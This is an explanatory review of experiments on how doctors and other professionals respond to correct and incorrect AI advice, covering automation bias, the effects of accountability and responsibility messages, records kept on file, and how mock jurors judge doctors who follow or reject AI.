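Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Sánchez reports a median score of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have asked the model poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If newer models are more accurate, doctors lose more accuracy by ignoring them.

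In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists kept most of their wrong answers despite correct advice from the AI, although they knew it was about 80% accurate. In the 1,953 cases where only the dermatologist or only the AI was right at first, the AI was right 71% of the time (1,384 cases).

The doctors kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong, mainly because they resisted nearly all advice that conflicted with their own answers. They gave up their answer in 14% of these conflicts when the advice was wrong and in only 10% when it was right.

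The scoring exaggerates this a little. An answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a small shift could make a correct answer wrong, while correcting a wrong answer usually took a larger shift. Küper and colleagues found that the dermatologists moved only very slightly further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice.

The nurses and physicians in the pilot study accepted 84% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. They followed far more wrong advice than the dermatologists but were better at telling good advice from bad. A low rate of following wrong advice is therefore not enough to show that human oversight is working, because a doctor who ignored the AI entirely would have a rate of zero.

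### Why reliance varies so much

Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect decision by 26%. That average covers very different tasks, and studies measure reliance in different ways.

Wrong AI advice added seven percentage points to the dermatologists' error rate. The advice was wrong for 1,115 of their judgements. They had answered 546 of these (49%) incorrectly before seeing the advice, and 625 (56%) of their final answers were wrong. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses they received, but they gave no first answers, so we can't tell how many of those errors they would have made without the advice.

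The order of advice may also change behaviour itself. A dermatologist who has just committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, while a doctor who sees the advice together with the case may never form an independent view. On average, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the advice. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the pathologists had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, and the AI's estimate influenced their final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did. This difference is consistent with people sticking to an answer they have just given, but the two experiments also differed in specialty and task. A proper test would randomly vary the order of advice on the same cases.

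More experienced doctors tend to rely less on AI. More experienced dermatologists were better at resisting wrong advice but also less likely to take up correct advice. Those with more than five years' experience gained about one percentage point of accuracy from the AI, much the same as their less experienced colleagues. The pathologists also relied on AI less as their experience and their confidence in their unaided estimates increased. Medical expertise offered little protection in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, probably because the disease was fictitious and no participant had clinical experience of it.

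How easily a doctor can check the advice probably matters as well. Sánchez argues that AI helps most when it points to something a doctor can inspect. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look again. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one from scratch, so a doctor may save effort by accepting or ignoring it. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis because the trials did not test it.

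AI advice can be hard to check even when the evidence is on screen. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw every outcome, but to test the classification they had to keep track of treated and untreated patients in two groups. They might have noticed the error if they had seen a running table of recovery rates, but nobody has tested this.

Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more common. The pathologists judged half of the images under a time limit. With the limit, they abandoned correct estimates no more often than without it, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI overall when time was short.

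Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, compared notes from doctors who had its help with notes from doctors who did not. A classification analysis could barely tell the two sets apart, which the paper treats as strong evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's assessments directly. But if the chatbot usually reached the conclusions doctors would have reached on their own, they could have copied it without changing their notes much. The comparison also doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, where copying would do harm.

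### Doctors who adapt the advice

Most of these experiments treat advice as something a doctor either follows or rejects, but doctors can often partly follow advice about a treatment plan. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied this with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. They chose how much fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to give drugs that raise blood pressure. Each case had 14 to 16 possible plans, and five experts had rated every plan beforehand.

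The researchers chose difficult cases. In an analysis of 6,928 past patients, they had estimated that following the AI's recommendations would have led to better outcomes overall than their doctors' decisions did. This advantage disappeared for some groups of complex patients. A doctor who learns that a system performs well on average may therefore trust it too much in the cases where she most wants help.

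| Advice | Physicians who chose a best-rated plan | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than if they had copied it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without AI, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not establish that poor advice improved decisions.

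The recommendation influenced the physicians' choices. They chose exactly the recommended plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% for physicians who had not seen it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Many others chose a neighbouring plan, for example by accepting the suggested amount of fluid but changing the drugs. With poor advice, they did this 39% of the time, compared with 26% without AI. With good advice, they did it less often than unaided physicians. Choosing neighbouring plans seems to have protected them from poor advice, because in those cases such plans were much more likely than more distant ones to be among the best.

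This kind of adaptation works only if the advice is nearly right. If the best plan had been far from the recommended one, moving partway towards the recommendation would have made the decision worse. Diagnosis also leaves less room for compromise. If a note wrongly lists depression, a therapist cannot correct it by choosing a diagnosis halfway to bipolar disorder, although she can keep both possibilities open and ask another question.

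Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation may have prompted physicians to reconsider the case. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One spent more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The study did not vary how accountable the physicians felt, so it cannot show whether feeling watched improved their decisions.

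## Experiments that made people answer for decisions taken with automated aids

In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people use automated advice better when they have to answer for their decisions. They gave students an automated aid during simulated flights and made some of them accountable. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of the kind automation bias produces.

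### Why accountability helped the students

The flight task in Skitka's NASA report, which comes from the same research programme, shows how easily students could come to depend on the aid. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took more constant attention than anything else, and they had only ten seconds to respond when a gauge drifted into its red zone. The aid's messages appeared in a corner of the screen, so students could get through most of a flight by steering and reading the messages.

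Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance. A student who relies on the aid to flag problems stops checking the gauges, and so misses a problem the aid doesn't flag. They attributed commission errors to students failing to take in other information and believing that the aid's judgement was superior.

The failure to look seems the better supported of those two causes. In the experiment in Skitka's report, all the students with the aid remembered that the gauges were always right. They also underestimated the aid, estimating its accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%. Yet only one of them avoided commission errors altogether, and 23% obeyed all six false directives. People who rate the gauges above the aid and still follow the aid have probably not checked the gauges. However, these students gave their estimates after the flights and may have trusted the aid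 more while flying.

If inattention is the main cause, it makes sense that accountability for accuracy would help, because it gives students a reason to look at the gauges. What they have to answer for should matter too, since a student who had to justify only her steering would have little reason to look away from the target.

People who share a task can feel less accountable for it. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) describe this as diffusion of responsibility, in which people unconsciously leave part of their duty to a co-worker, and they apply the idea to machines as well. They also cite a flight experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Adding a second person is therefore not enough to prevent the bias, perhaps because each can assume that the other is checking.

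### Pilots who felt accountable

Professional pilots did not respond to accountability as the students had. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

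An earlier abstract from the same group, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), reports this association in both students and commercial pilots. The researchers did not assign how accountable participants felt, so the finding is a correlation that a third factor could produce. It does not establish that accountability works once people internalise it.

In a made-up example, 20 of 40 pilots are careful by habit and make one error each, while the other 20 make three each. Feeling accountable has no effect on errors, but 16 of the careful pilots report feeling accountable and only four of the others do.

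| Invented example | Meticulous pilots | Other pilots | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt accountable | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Did not feel accountable | 4 | 16 | 2.6 |

The pilots who felt accountable made slightly more than half as many errors as the others, but the feeling may not have caused the difference. A pilot who has just checked every reading may describe herself as accountable because she checked them.

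Mosier and colleagues also found the association in a post hoc analysis, one they had not planned in advance. Such analyses produce more false positives because researchers can try several comparisons. If researchers make ten independent comparisons and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold is about 40%.

The instruction may have failed because pilots already expect others to scrutinise their flying. Students in a laboratory have less at stake and more room to change. Clinicians are more like the pilots, so the student result may not apply to them. The 2000 experiment with trainee therapists, which involved no machine, also found no effect of accountability. Still, a non-significant result does not rule out a modest benefit, and the study may have included too few pilots to detect one.

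### When the aid was less reliable

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 students to identify targets in a simulated combat task. The students had an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and only some students were held accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

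The result is encouraging, but accountable students might have ignored the aid rather than judged its advice more carefully. Suppose each decision has two possible answers and students working alone would be right 75% of the time. Students who always follow the aid will be right 60% or 80% of the time, depending on which version they have. Students who ignore it will be right 75% of the time with either version, which avoids the harm from the worse aid but also loses the benefit of the better one.

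To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look separately at decisions where the aid was right and decisions where it was wrong.

The experiment was also small for this kind of comparison. If the students were divided equally, each combination of reliability and accountability had 13, and an estimate of how much accountability changed the effect of reliability would have a margin of error of about ±1.1 standard deviations. Chance alone can make a difference statistically significant in one group of 26 and not in another.

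In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) raises another problem with earlier experiments. The researcher was present as an authority figure, and people tend to comply with authority, so the students might have responded to the researcher as well as to the prospect of justifying their decisions.

Wilkins tested 40 people without an authority figure present. They played a computer simulation in which they could share resources with an automated agent. Half expected an interview about it afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the scores of both the player and the agent, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

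This is some evidence that accountability can change behaviour without a supervisor in the room. But the instructions led one group to expect an interview and the other to believe it was unobserved, so the difference between them might come simply from the prospect of being recorded. Sharing resources with an agent is also a different skill from spotting its mistakes.

### Telling people they are responsible, or telling them the system errs

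Kupfer and colleagues compared an instruction about responsibility with a warning about errors. Their 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, played the role of recruiters. In each of two tasks, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers deliberately had the dashboard overrate two applicants in each task who lacked an essential requirement and underrate one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

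Everyone received basic information about the dashboard. One group also learned that AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all the relevant information. Another group read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings and that they were responsible for the decision. They also expected to be asked about their reasoning afterwards.

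| Average | Basic information | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

In the first task, participants warned about errors opened significantly more of the detailed pages than those given only basic information. In the second task, that difference was not significant, but the warned group spent more time on the deepest level of the dashboard, which held transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. The responsibility group did not differ significantly from the basic-information group on any measure of checking.

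These results don't establish that a warning works better than responsibility. In the first task, the responsibility group opened 2.2 more detailed pages than the basic-information group, with a 95% interval from −3.9 to 8.2, which includes the warning's effect of 6.9 pages. The warned group opened 4.7 more pages than the responsibility group, with an interval from about −0.6 to 10, calculated from the two groups' averages and standard deviations. The responsibility instruction might have had no effect, or one nearly as large as the warning's.

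Both instructions told participants to verify the ratings, but only the warning gave them a reason to expect mistakes. The warning was also the only one to state outright that AI had rated the applicants, so the source label might have contributed to the extra checking. Kupfer and colleagues note that in Skitka's training experiment, too, students who had learned about automation bias did better than those who were only prompted to verify. Knowing how a system fails may help people more than a general instruction to check it, because it tells them what to look for.

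Participants who read the responsibility instruction did take it in. They agreed more strongly than the basic-information group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). If feeling responsible were what made the pilots check, this group should have checked more, but it showed no detectable increase. However, the question is a poor measure of how responsible people felt, because it asked about checking and the motive for it together, and the basic-information group had read nothing about the law.

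Participants who checked more also chose better applicants. In the first task, the correlation between detailed pages opened and correct choices was 0.49. Yet the warned group, which opened more pages, did not make significantly better choices than the others. This looks like another correlation that disappears when researchers intervene, but the experiment was too small to confirm that. If the correlation were entirely causal, the warned group's extra pages would have added only about 0.25 correct choices in the first task. The observed gain was 0.29. In the second task, the predicted gain was about 0.15, but the warned group made 0.07 fewer correct choices than the others. Each observed difference is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction.

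The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly than the basic-information group did (4.26 against 3.72 out of five), although its choices were not significantly better. This could indicate worse calibration, but the higher score partly reflects the work participants had done, because two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether they had considered all the information and checked the assessments.

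### Answering for the process or the result

Kupfer and colleagues, citing a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates among others, suggest that their responsibility instruction failed because decisions improve when people answer for the process, not when they answer for the outcome. In that account, process accountability leads people to use more of the available information, which improves their judgement if the information is relevant and can make it worse if it is not. Outcome accountability puts people under pressure without guidance on how to do better, and can make their judgements vary more for no good reason.

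The distinction doesn't explain the dashboard result very well. Participants in the responsibility group expected questions about the reasoning behind their choices, which is a form of process accountability. The flight experiment doesn't fit the theory well either. Accountability for overall performance or decision accuracy reduced errors, although both are closer to results than to ways of reasoning. Sharon and colleagues also found no overall advantage for process accountability when they pooled nine laboratory experiments.

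The task may explain why accountability for results worked in the simulator. The students knew that the gauges were always right and could check them at a glance. A student who wanted a better result could do so by checking them, so any extra effort went to relevant information. The recruiters had to open page after page within ten minutes and work out which details mattered. Clinicians are usually closer to the recruiters, since few AI suggestions can be checked quickly against a source that is always right.

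The effect of accountability may depend as much on when people learn of it and whom they will answer to as on what they answer for. Wilkins reports that Lerner and Tetlock, in their 1999 review of the research, found the greatest benefits when people learned before making a decision that they would have to justify themselves to an unknown audience. People who don't know what the audience thinks have to prepare for several possible objections, whereas those who know its view can adopt it.

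Wilkins objects that real audiences, such as managers and voters, are rarely unknown. But a therapist may know her supervisor well and still not know what the supervisor thinks of this patient. That uncertainty should be enough to discourage her from conforming. It would disappear if the supervisor had written the intake note or had already endorsed the AI's suggestion.

Wilkins describes a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received than people who were not accountable. If the same happened with an intake form that reads "probable depression", accountable clinicians would give less weight to that supplied hypothesis. However, the experiment concerned judgements between people and involved no automated aid.

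### Predictions for clinicians using AI

None of these experiments tested clinicians judging patients with AI advice, so the following are predictions from the theory. Suppose an AI suggests depression, and the therapist knows beforehand that she will have to explain her reasoning to a supervisor whose view she does not know. The theory predicts that she will look at more evidence before accepting the suggestion and make fewer commission errors. The benefit should be greatest when the extra evidence helps distinguish between the possible diagnoses, as an earlier week of little sleep and unusual energy would.

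Accountability should help less, or even do harm, when the record contains many details that fit every diagnosis. A therapist who expects to explain how she used the record may feel obliged to give each detail some weight, and could then reject a correct suggestion for no good reason.

Process accountability should also reduce omission errors, but only if it covers cases in which the AI raised no concern. If supervisors ask therapists to explain only the alerts they overrode, nobody has to explain a suicide risk that both the software and the therapist missed. Such a rule would also make it easier to agree with the AI than to override it, which could increase commission errors.

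Outcome accountability should make the therapist try harder but decide less consistently. Suppose an AI chooses between two diagnoses and is right 80% of the time, and she can't tell which suggestions are wrong. If she follows every suggestion, she will also be right 80% of the time. If a few bad outcomes lead her to reject one suggestion in five at random, she will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Judging her on results should work better if she gets rapid feedback and has a reliable way to check the AI, as the students had with their gauges.

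If a clinician knows the view of the person she answers to, she will probably lean towards it whether the AI is right or wrong. She is likely to accept more of the AI's suggestions, both correct and wrong, if her manager has praised the software, and to reject more of both if her supervisor distrusts it. A hospital could easily mistake the effect of a manager's praise for an improvement. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and pressure to agree raises her acceptance of correct suggestions from 80% to 90% and of wrong ones from 40% to 50%. Her overall accuracy would rise from 76% to 82%, even though she would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

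## Physicians told how responsibility is shared with the AI

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had physicians in China diagnose written cases with AI advice. They told some physicians that the clinician alone was responsible for the diagnosis, and others that the clinician and the AI shared responsibility equally. Neither message improved accuracy, but physicians who were reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI did much better than those who received no message.

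### Ten cases and four messages

The 96 licensed physicians took part online. About half had more than six years of practice, and nearly 80% had used AI tools for at least six months. Liu and Wu adapted ten cases from China's national medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult.

For each case, the physician gave a first diagnosis and rated her confidence from 1 to 7. She then saw a diagnosis and a rationale from GPT-5.2 and recorded whether its diagnosis matched hers. She went on to the next case if they matched; otherwise, she could revise her diagnosis and rate her confidence again.

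The trial's protocol, filed under the same title as the paper, describes the messages without quoting them. The control group received no message. The full-responsibility group read that the clinician bore sole responsibility for the final decision, whether or not AI was involved. The equal-responsibility group read that the clinician and the AI system shared responsibility equally. The dynamic-responsibility group saw the AI's confidence in its advice. When a physician in this group disagreed with the AI, the system also prompted her to verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision.

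Each group had 24 physicians and so produced 240 final diagnoses.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% interval) | Calibration score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 142 (59.2%) | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 143 (59.6%) | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 119 (49.6%) | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 172 (71.7%) | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

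The gain in the dynamic group is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), even with the threshold lowered to about 0.008 to account for the six possible comparisons between groups. The lower accuracy in the equal group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Why the full-responsibility message may have added nothing

The full-responsibility group got one more diagnosis right than the control group. The interval includes a gain of almost ten points, so the experiment doesn't show that such a message is useless.

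Physicians may also have assumed they were responsible before anyone told them. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a study of explainable AI, said of prescribing that "it's still 100% on me". If the control group thought the same, the two groups differed only in whether they had read on a screen that they were responsible. The pilots in the cockpit study and the trainee therapists in the 2000 experiment may have failed to respond for a similar reason.

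Liu and Wu take the result to suggest that liability pressure alone may not overcome cognitive biases. But these physicians faced no liability, because the patients were fictitious. Judging by the protocol's description of the messages, nobody told the physicians to expect a review or to justify their diagnoses either, so the intervention was weaker than accountability in the usual sense. A doctor who expects to explain a diagnosis to a colleague might behave differently.

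### Whether sharing responsibility weakens vigilance

Diffusion of responsibility predicts that physicians who share a duty with an AI will leave part of it to the AI. The equal-responsibility group should then have examined the AI's advice less critically, accepted more of its errors and done worse. The group's lower accuracy and poor calibration score are both consistent with this, and the calibration score differed clearly from the control group's (p < 0.001).

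Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they present diffusion of responsibility only as a plausible explanation. The message may instead have worked as a recommendation of the AI. Physicians told that it carries half the responsibility could assume it is competent and trust it more, while checking as carefully as before. The physicians may also have understood the message in different ways. The paper describes responsibility as divided between clinicians and the AI's developers, who can compensate an injured patient, whereas the protocol describes sharing it with the AI system itself, which can't.

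The physicians in the equal group reported less mental effort and better collaboration than the control group, although they had the lowest accuracy of the four groups. A hospital that surveyed its staff about such a system could easily conclude that it was working well.

### What the calibration score measures

Liu and Wu rescaled confidence to run from 0 to 1, scored each diagnosis as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and defined calibration as the absolute gap between confidence and score. If this gap was calculated for each case and then averaged, the dynamic group's result could hardly have been 0.04. About 28% of that group's diagnoses were wrong, so full confidence in every diagnosis would have given an average gap of 0.28. Even if the physicians had rated their confidence 7 out of 7 for every correct diagnosis, their ratings for the wrong ones would have had to average below 2 to reach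 0.04. Physicians who doubted a diagnosis that much would probably have changed it.

The score therefore probably compares averages, such as a physician's average confidence with the share of cases she got right. The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), supports this reading because it describes a comparison of confidence with accuracy "across all tasks". The scores in the dynamic group had a standard deviation of 0.084, twice their average. Such a wide spread is unlikely if no score can fall below zero, so some physicians' underconfidence may have cancelled out others' overconfidence in the average.

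A score based on averages is a weaker measure of whether physicians recognise their errors. A physician who gets seven of ten cases right and has a confidence of about 0.7 in each would score almost perfectly, even with no idea which three are wrong.

If the score is average confidence minus average accuracy, adding the two columns of the table gives each group's average confidence, which is about 0.74 in the control group, 0.76 in the dynamic group and 0.88 in the equal group. The dynamic group's calibration would then have improved almost entirely because its physicians got more cases right, rather than because they became more cautious. The equal group would have become more confident while probably becoming less accurate, which is the experiment's best evidence that telling physicians they share responsibility can do harm.

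### More reliance, but opposite results

Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups endorsed the AI's reasoning and revised their diagnoses more often than physicians in the control and full-responsibility groups. These two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, but one ended up about ten points below the control group and the other more than 12 points above it.

Liu and Wu do not report how many of the ten cases GPT-5.2 diagnosed correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy alone could not explain the opposite results, because all the groups used it to diagnose the same cases. If both groups had accepted more of its advice, whether right or wrong, their accuracy should have moved in the same direction.

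The groups may have accepted different advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicians in each group start with 55 correct diagnoses out of 100 and change 25, but those in the dynamic group are much better at choosing which to change. They correct 21 errors and abandon 4 right answers, leaving 72 correct. Physicians in the equal group correct 10 errors and abandon 15 right answers, leaving 50 correct.

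This explanation requires the AI to have been wrong in at least two of the ten cases. A physician who adopts its diagnosis can lose a right answer only when the AI is wrong, so a single wrong case could not produce 15 such losses in 100 diagnoses. But a recent language model would probably do well on licensing questions. If GPT-5.2 got nine or ten of the cases right, relying on it more should have helped the equal group, and the group's low accuracy would be hard to explain by deference to the AI.

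The groups may also have differed in accuracy from the start. Liu and Wu found no significant differences in the accuracy of first diagnoses, but with 24 physicians per group, a gap of eight or nine points could easily go undetected. Comparing each physician's final accuracy with their initial accuracy would remove this problem. Reporting results separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong would show whether the dynamic group had become more selective.

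### The reminder or the prompt

Liu and Wu write that the groups differed only in how responsibility was allocated. But in the protocol, the dynamic group was also shown the AI's confidence level and told to verify the information, and the prompt arrived at the moment of disagreement. Any of these differences could have raised accuracy without making the physicians feel more responsible.

The confidence level is a particularly good candidate. If the AI was usually less confident when it was wrong, a physician could follow the confident advice and reject the rest. She would then revise as often as someone in the equal group, but more often when the AI was right. The dynamic group also reported less mental effort than the control group, which fits a helpful signal somewhat better than the more rigorous checking that Liu and Wu suggest.

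Other researchers have used confidence signals as an intervention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the nudge combines information about the language model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The nudge does not assign responsibility to anyone.

To isolate the reminder's effect, researchers could show every physician the same confidence level and interrupt all of them when they disagree with the AI. Some would read an instruction to check the findings, some a reminder that they are responsible, some both, and the rest a neutral message. This would take a larger trial. If the reminder accounted for half of the 12.5-point gain, the trial would need about 90 physicians who see it and 90 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

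Even if the prompt works, it offers no protection when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, for instance after reading the same misleading intake note, because it appears only when they disagree. Liu and Wu also acknowledge that clinicians might start to ignore such prompts after seeing them many times.

### How the trial was run

The ISRCTN entry lists the session as about ten minutes long, including the final questionnaire. That left physicians less than a minute to read each case, make a diagnosis, consider the AI's reasoning and decide whether to change their minds. Physicians this rushed may rely on simple cues far more than they would with a patient.

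Liu and Wu describe simple randomisation of 105 physicians, but after they excluded nine for failing attention checks, the four groups had exactly 24 physicians each. Chance alone would produce equal groups in only about one in 900 such trials, so the platform probably filled each group to a quota.

The researchers entered the trial in the ISRCTN registry only after it had ended. They say in the paper that they preregistered their outcomes and analyses on another platform before collecting data, but in the protocol they claim only to have done so before formal analysis. The ISRCTN entry also lists the first enrolment on 1 December 2025 and the ethics approval on 27 December. These discrepancies may be clerical errors, but preregistration must come before the data to prevent researchers from choosing favourable outcomes. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low but still advised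 readers to assess claims about the primary outcomes carefully.

The physicians also knew which message they had received, which is unavoidable in this kind of experiment. The dynamic group's gain may still be real, but given these problems, a hospital should wait for a replication before building the prompt into its software.

### When the AI's result stays on file

Medical records can also make doctors answerable, because a later reviewer may see that they overruled the AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a record affects how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI results in the first session, but in the other three a supposed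 AI system labelled each X-ray normal or abnormal, and was wrong on 12 of them.

The researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be deleted in one session and kept in the other two. In the last session, the system also drew a box around any area it considered suspicious. One radiologist doubted the cover story, so the analysis covers only the other five.

| Errors when the AI was wrong | Unneeded follow-up after a false "abnormal" | Missed cancer after a false "normal" |
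|---|---|---|
| Same X-rays without AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Wrong AI advice harmed decisions far more than keeping the AI's result on record did. Keeping the result raised unneeded follow-up by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03), but that is only about two of the 40 decisions made by five radiologists reading eight X-rays each. The difference in missed cancers was about one decision in 20 and could easily be due to chance.

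Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on file. A physician interviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation could affect their liability. The worry has some basis, since *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US experiments in which jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice.

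If this explanation is right, accountability can make automation bias worse. The flight students had a reason to check the gauges because they were held accountable for accuracy. A radiologist who expects a lawyer to ask why she overruled the AI has a reason to agree with it, even when the X-ray suggests otherwise. The radiologists believed in every session that senior colleagues would compare their performance, and wrong advice still misled them. The experiment had no group without that expectation, so it can't show whether the expectation helped.

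Neither Liu and Wu nor Bernstein and colleagues gave doctors the same advice labelled as coming from a person. A colleague's written opinion also stays on file, and a radiologist might be just as reluctant to contradict it.

### Requiring a signature

Hospitals can also ask clinicians to sign for what they do with AI advice. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) showed 292 people in Germany, 278 of them medical students, a fictitious system that predicted sepsis. Some participants had to sign to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the planned preventive measures.

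The signature had no detectable effect on trust in the system. It did increase participants' sense that the system threatened their professional identity, for instance by reducing their control over clinical decisions. The increase was 0.34 points on a five-point scale in the main analysis, though the simple correlation implies about half that. Average ratings of the threat were below 2, so few participants can have felt strongly threatened. Ackerhans and colleagues collected only opinions, and a doctor who resents having to sign might still check the patient's results more carefully before signing.

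## How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

Outside an experiment, a doctor who signs for a decision may have to defend it in court. In a US malpractice trial, jurors typically decide whether she met her duty of care by acting as a reasonably careful doctor would have in the same circumstances. The risk of a lawsuit gives her a reason to check an AI's output before relying on it. But if jurors judge her more harshly for errors she makes after rejecting the AI's advice, she also has a reason to follow advice she doubts.

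### A missed brain bleed

Mock jurors seem to be harsher on radiologists who contradict an AI that turns out to be right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated lawsuits from a study first published in NEJM AI in June 2025. According to *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025), a team led by Michael Bernstein presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two hypothetical cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

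The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. The other four varied whether an AI had found the abnormality, and some also gave the AI's error rate.

| Brain bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | about 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, jurors knew its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

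In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had also missed it. If the groups were of similar size, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 72.9% and 56%, but it could easily explain the difference between 56% and 50%. The study is therefore good evidence that contradicting a correct AI hurts a radiologist's defence, but weak evidence that sharing an error with an AI leaves her better off than having no AI.

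The penalty may be rational, because a careful radiologist could probably have found a bleed that software found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all missed bleeds are plain enough for any careful radiologist to see, and that the AI detects 95% of the plain ones and 60% of the subtle ones. If the AI flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, the chance that it was a plain one rises from 50% to 61%. If the AI also missed it, the chance falls to 11%.

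On this reasoning, the radiologist should benefit much more when the AI misses the bleed than she suffers when it finds it. The mock jurors showed the opposite pattern. Support for the patient rose by about 17 points when the AI found the bleed and fell by only about six when it didn't. They may have seen overruling a warning as a fault in itself. Bernstein suspects that people tend to assume AI is always right.

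The study had no version in which a second radiologist, instead of the AI, found the bleed. Jurors might judge a radiologist who overruled a colleague just as harshly, so the penalty may have little to do with the warning coming from a machine.

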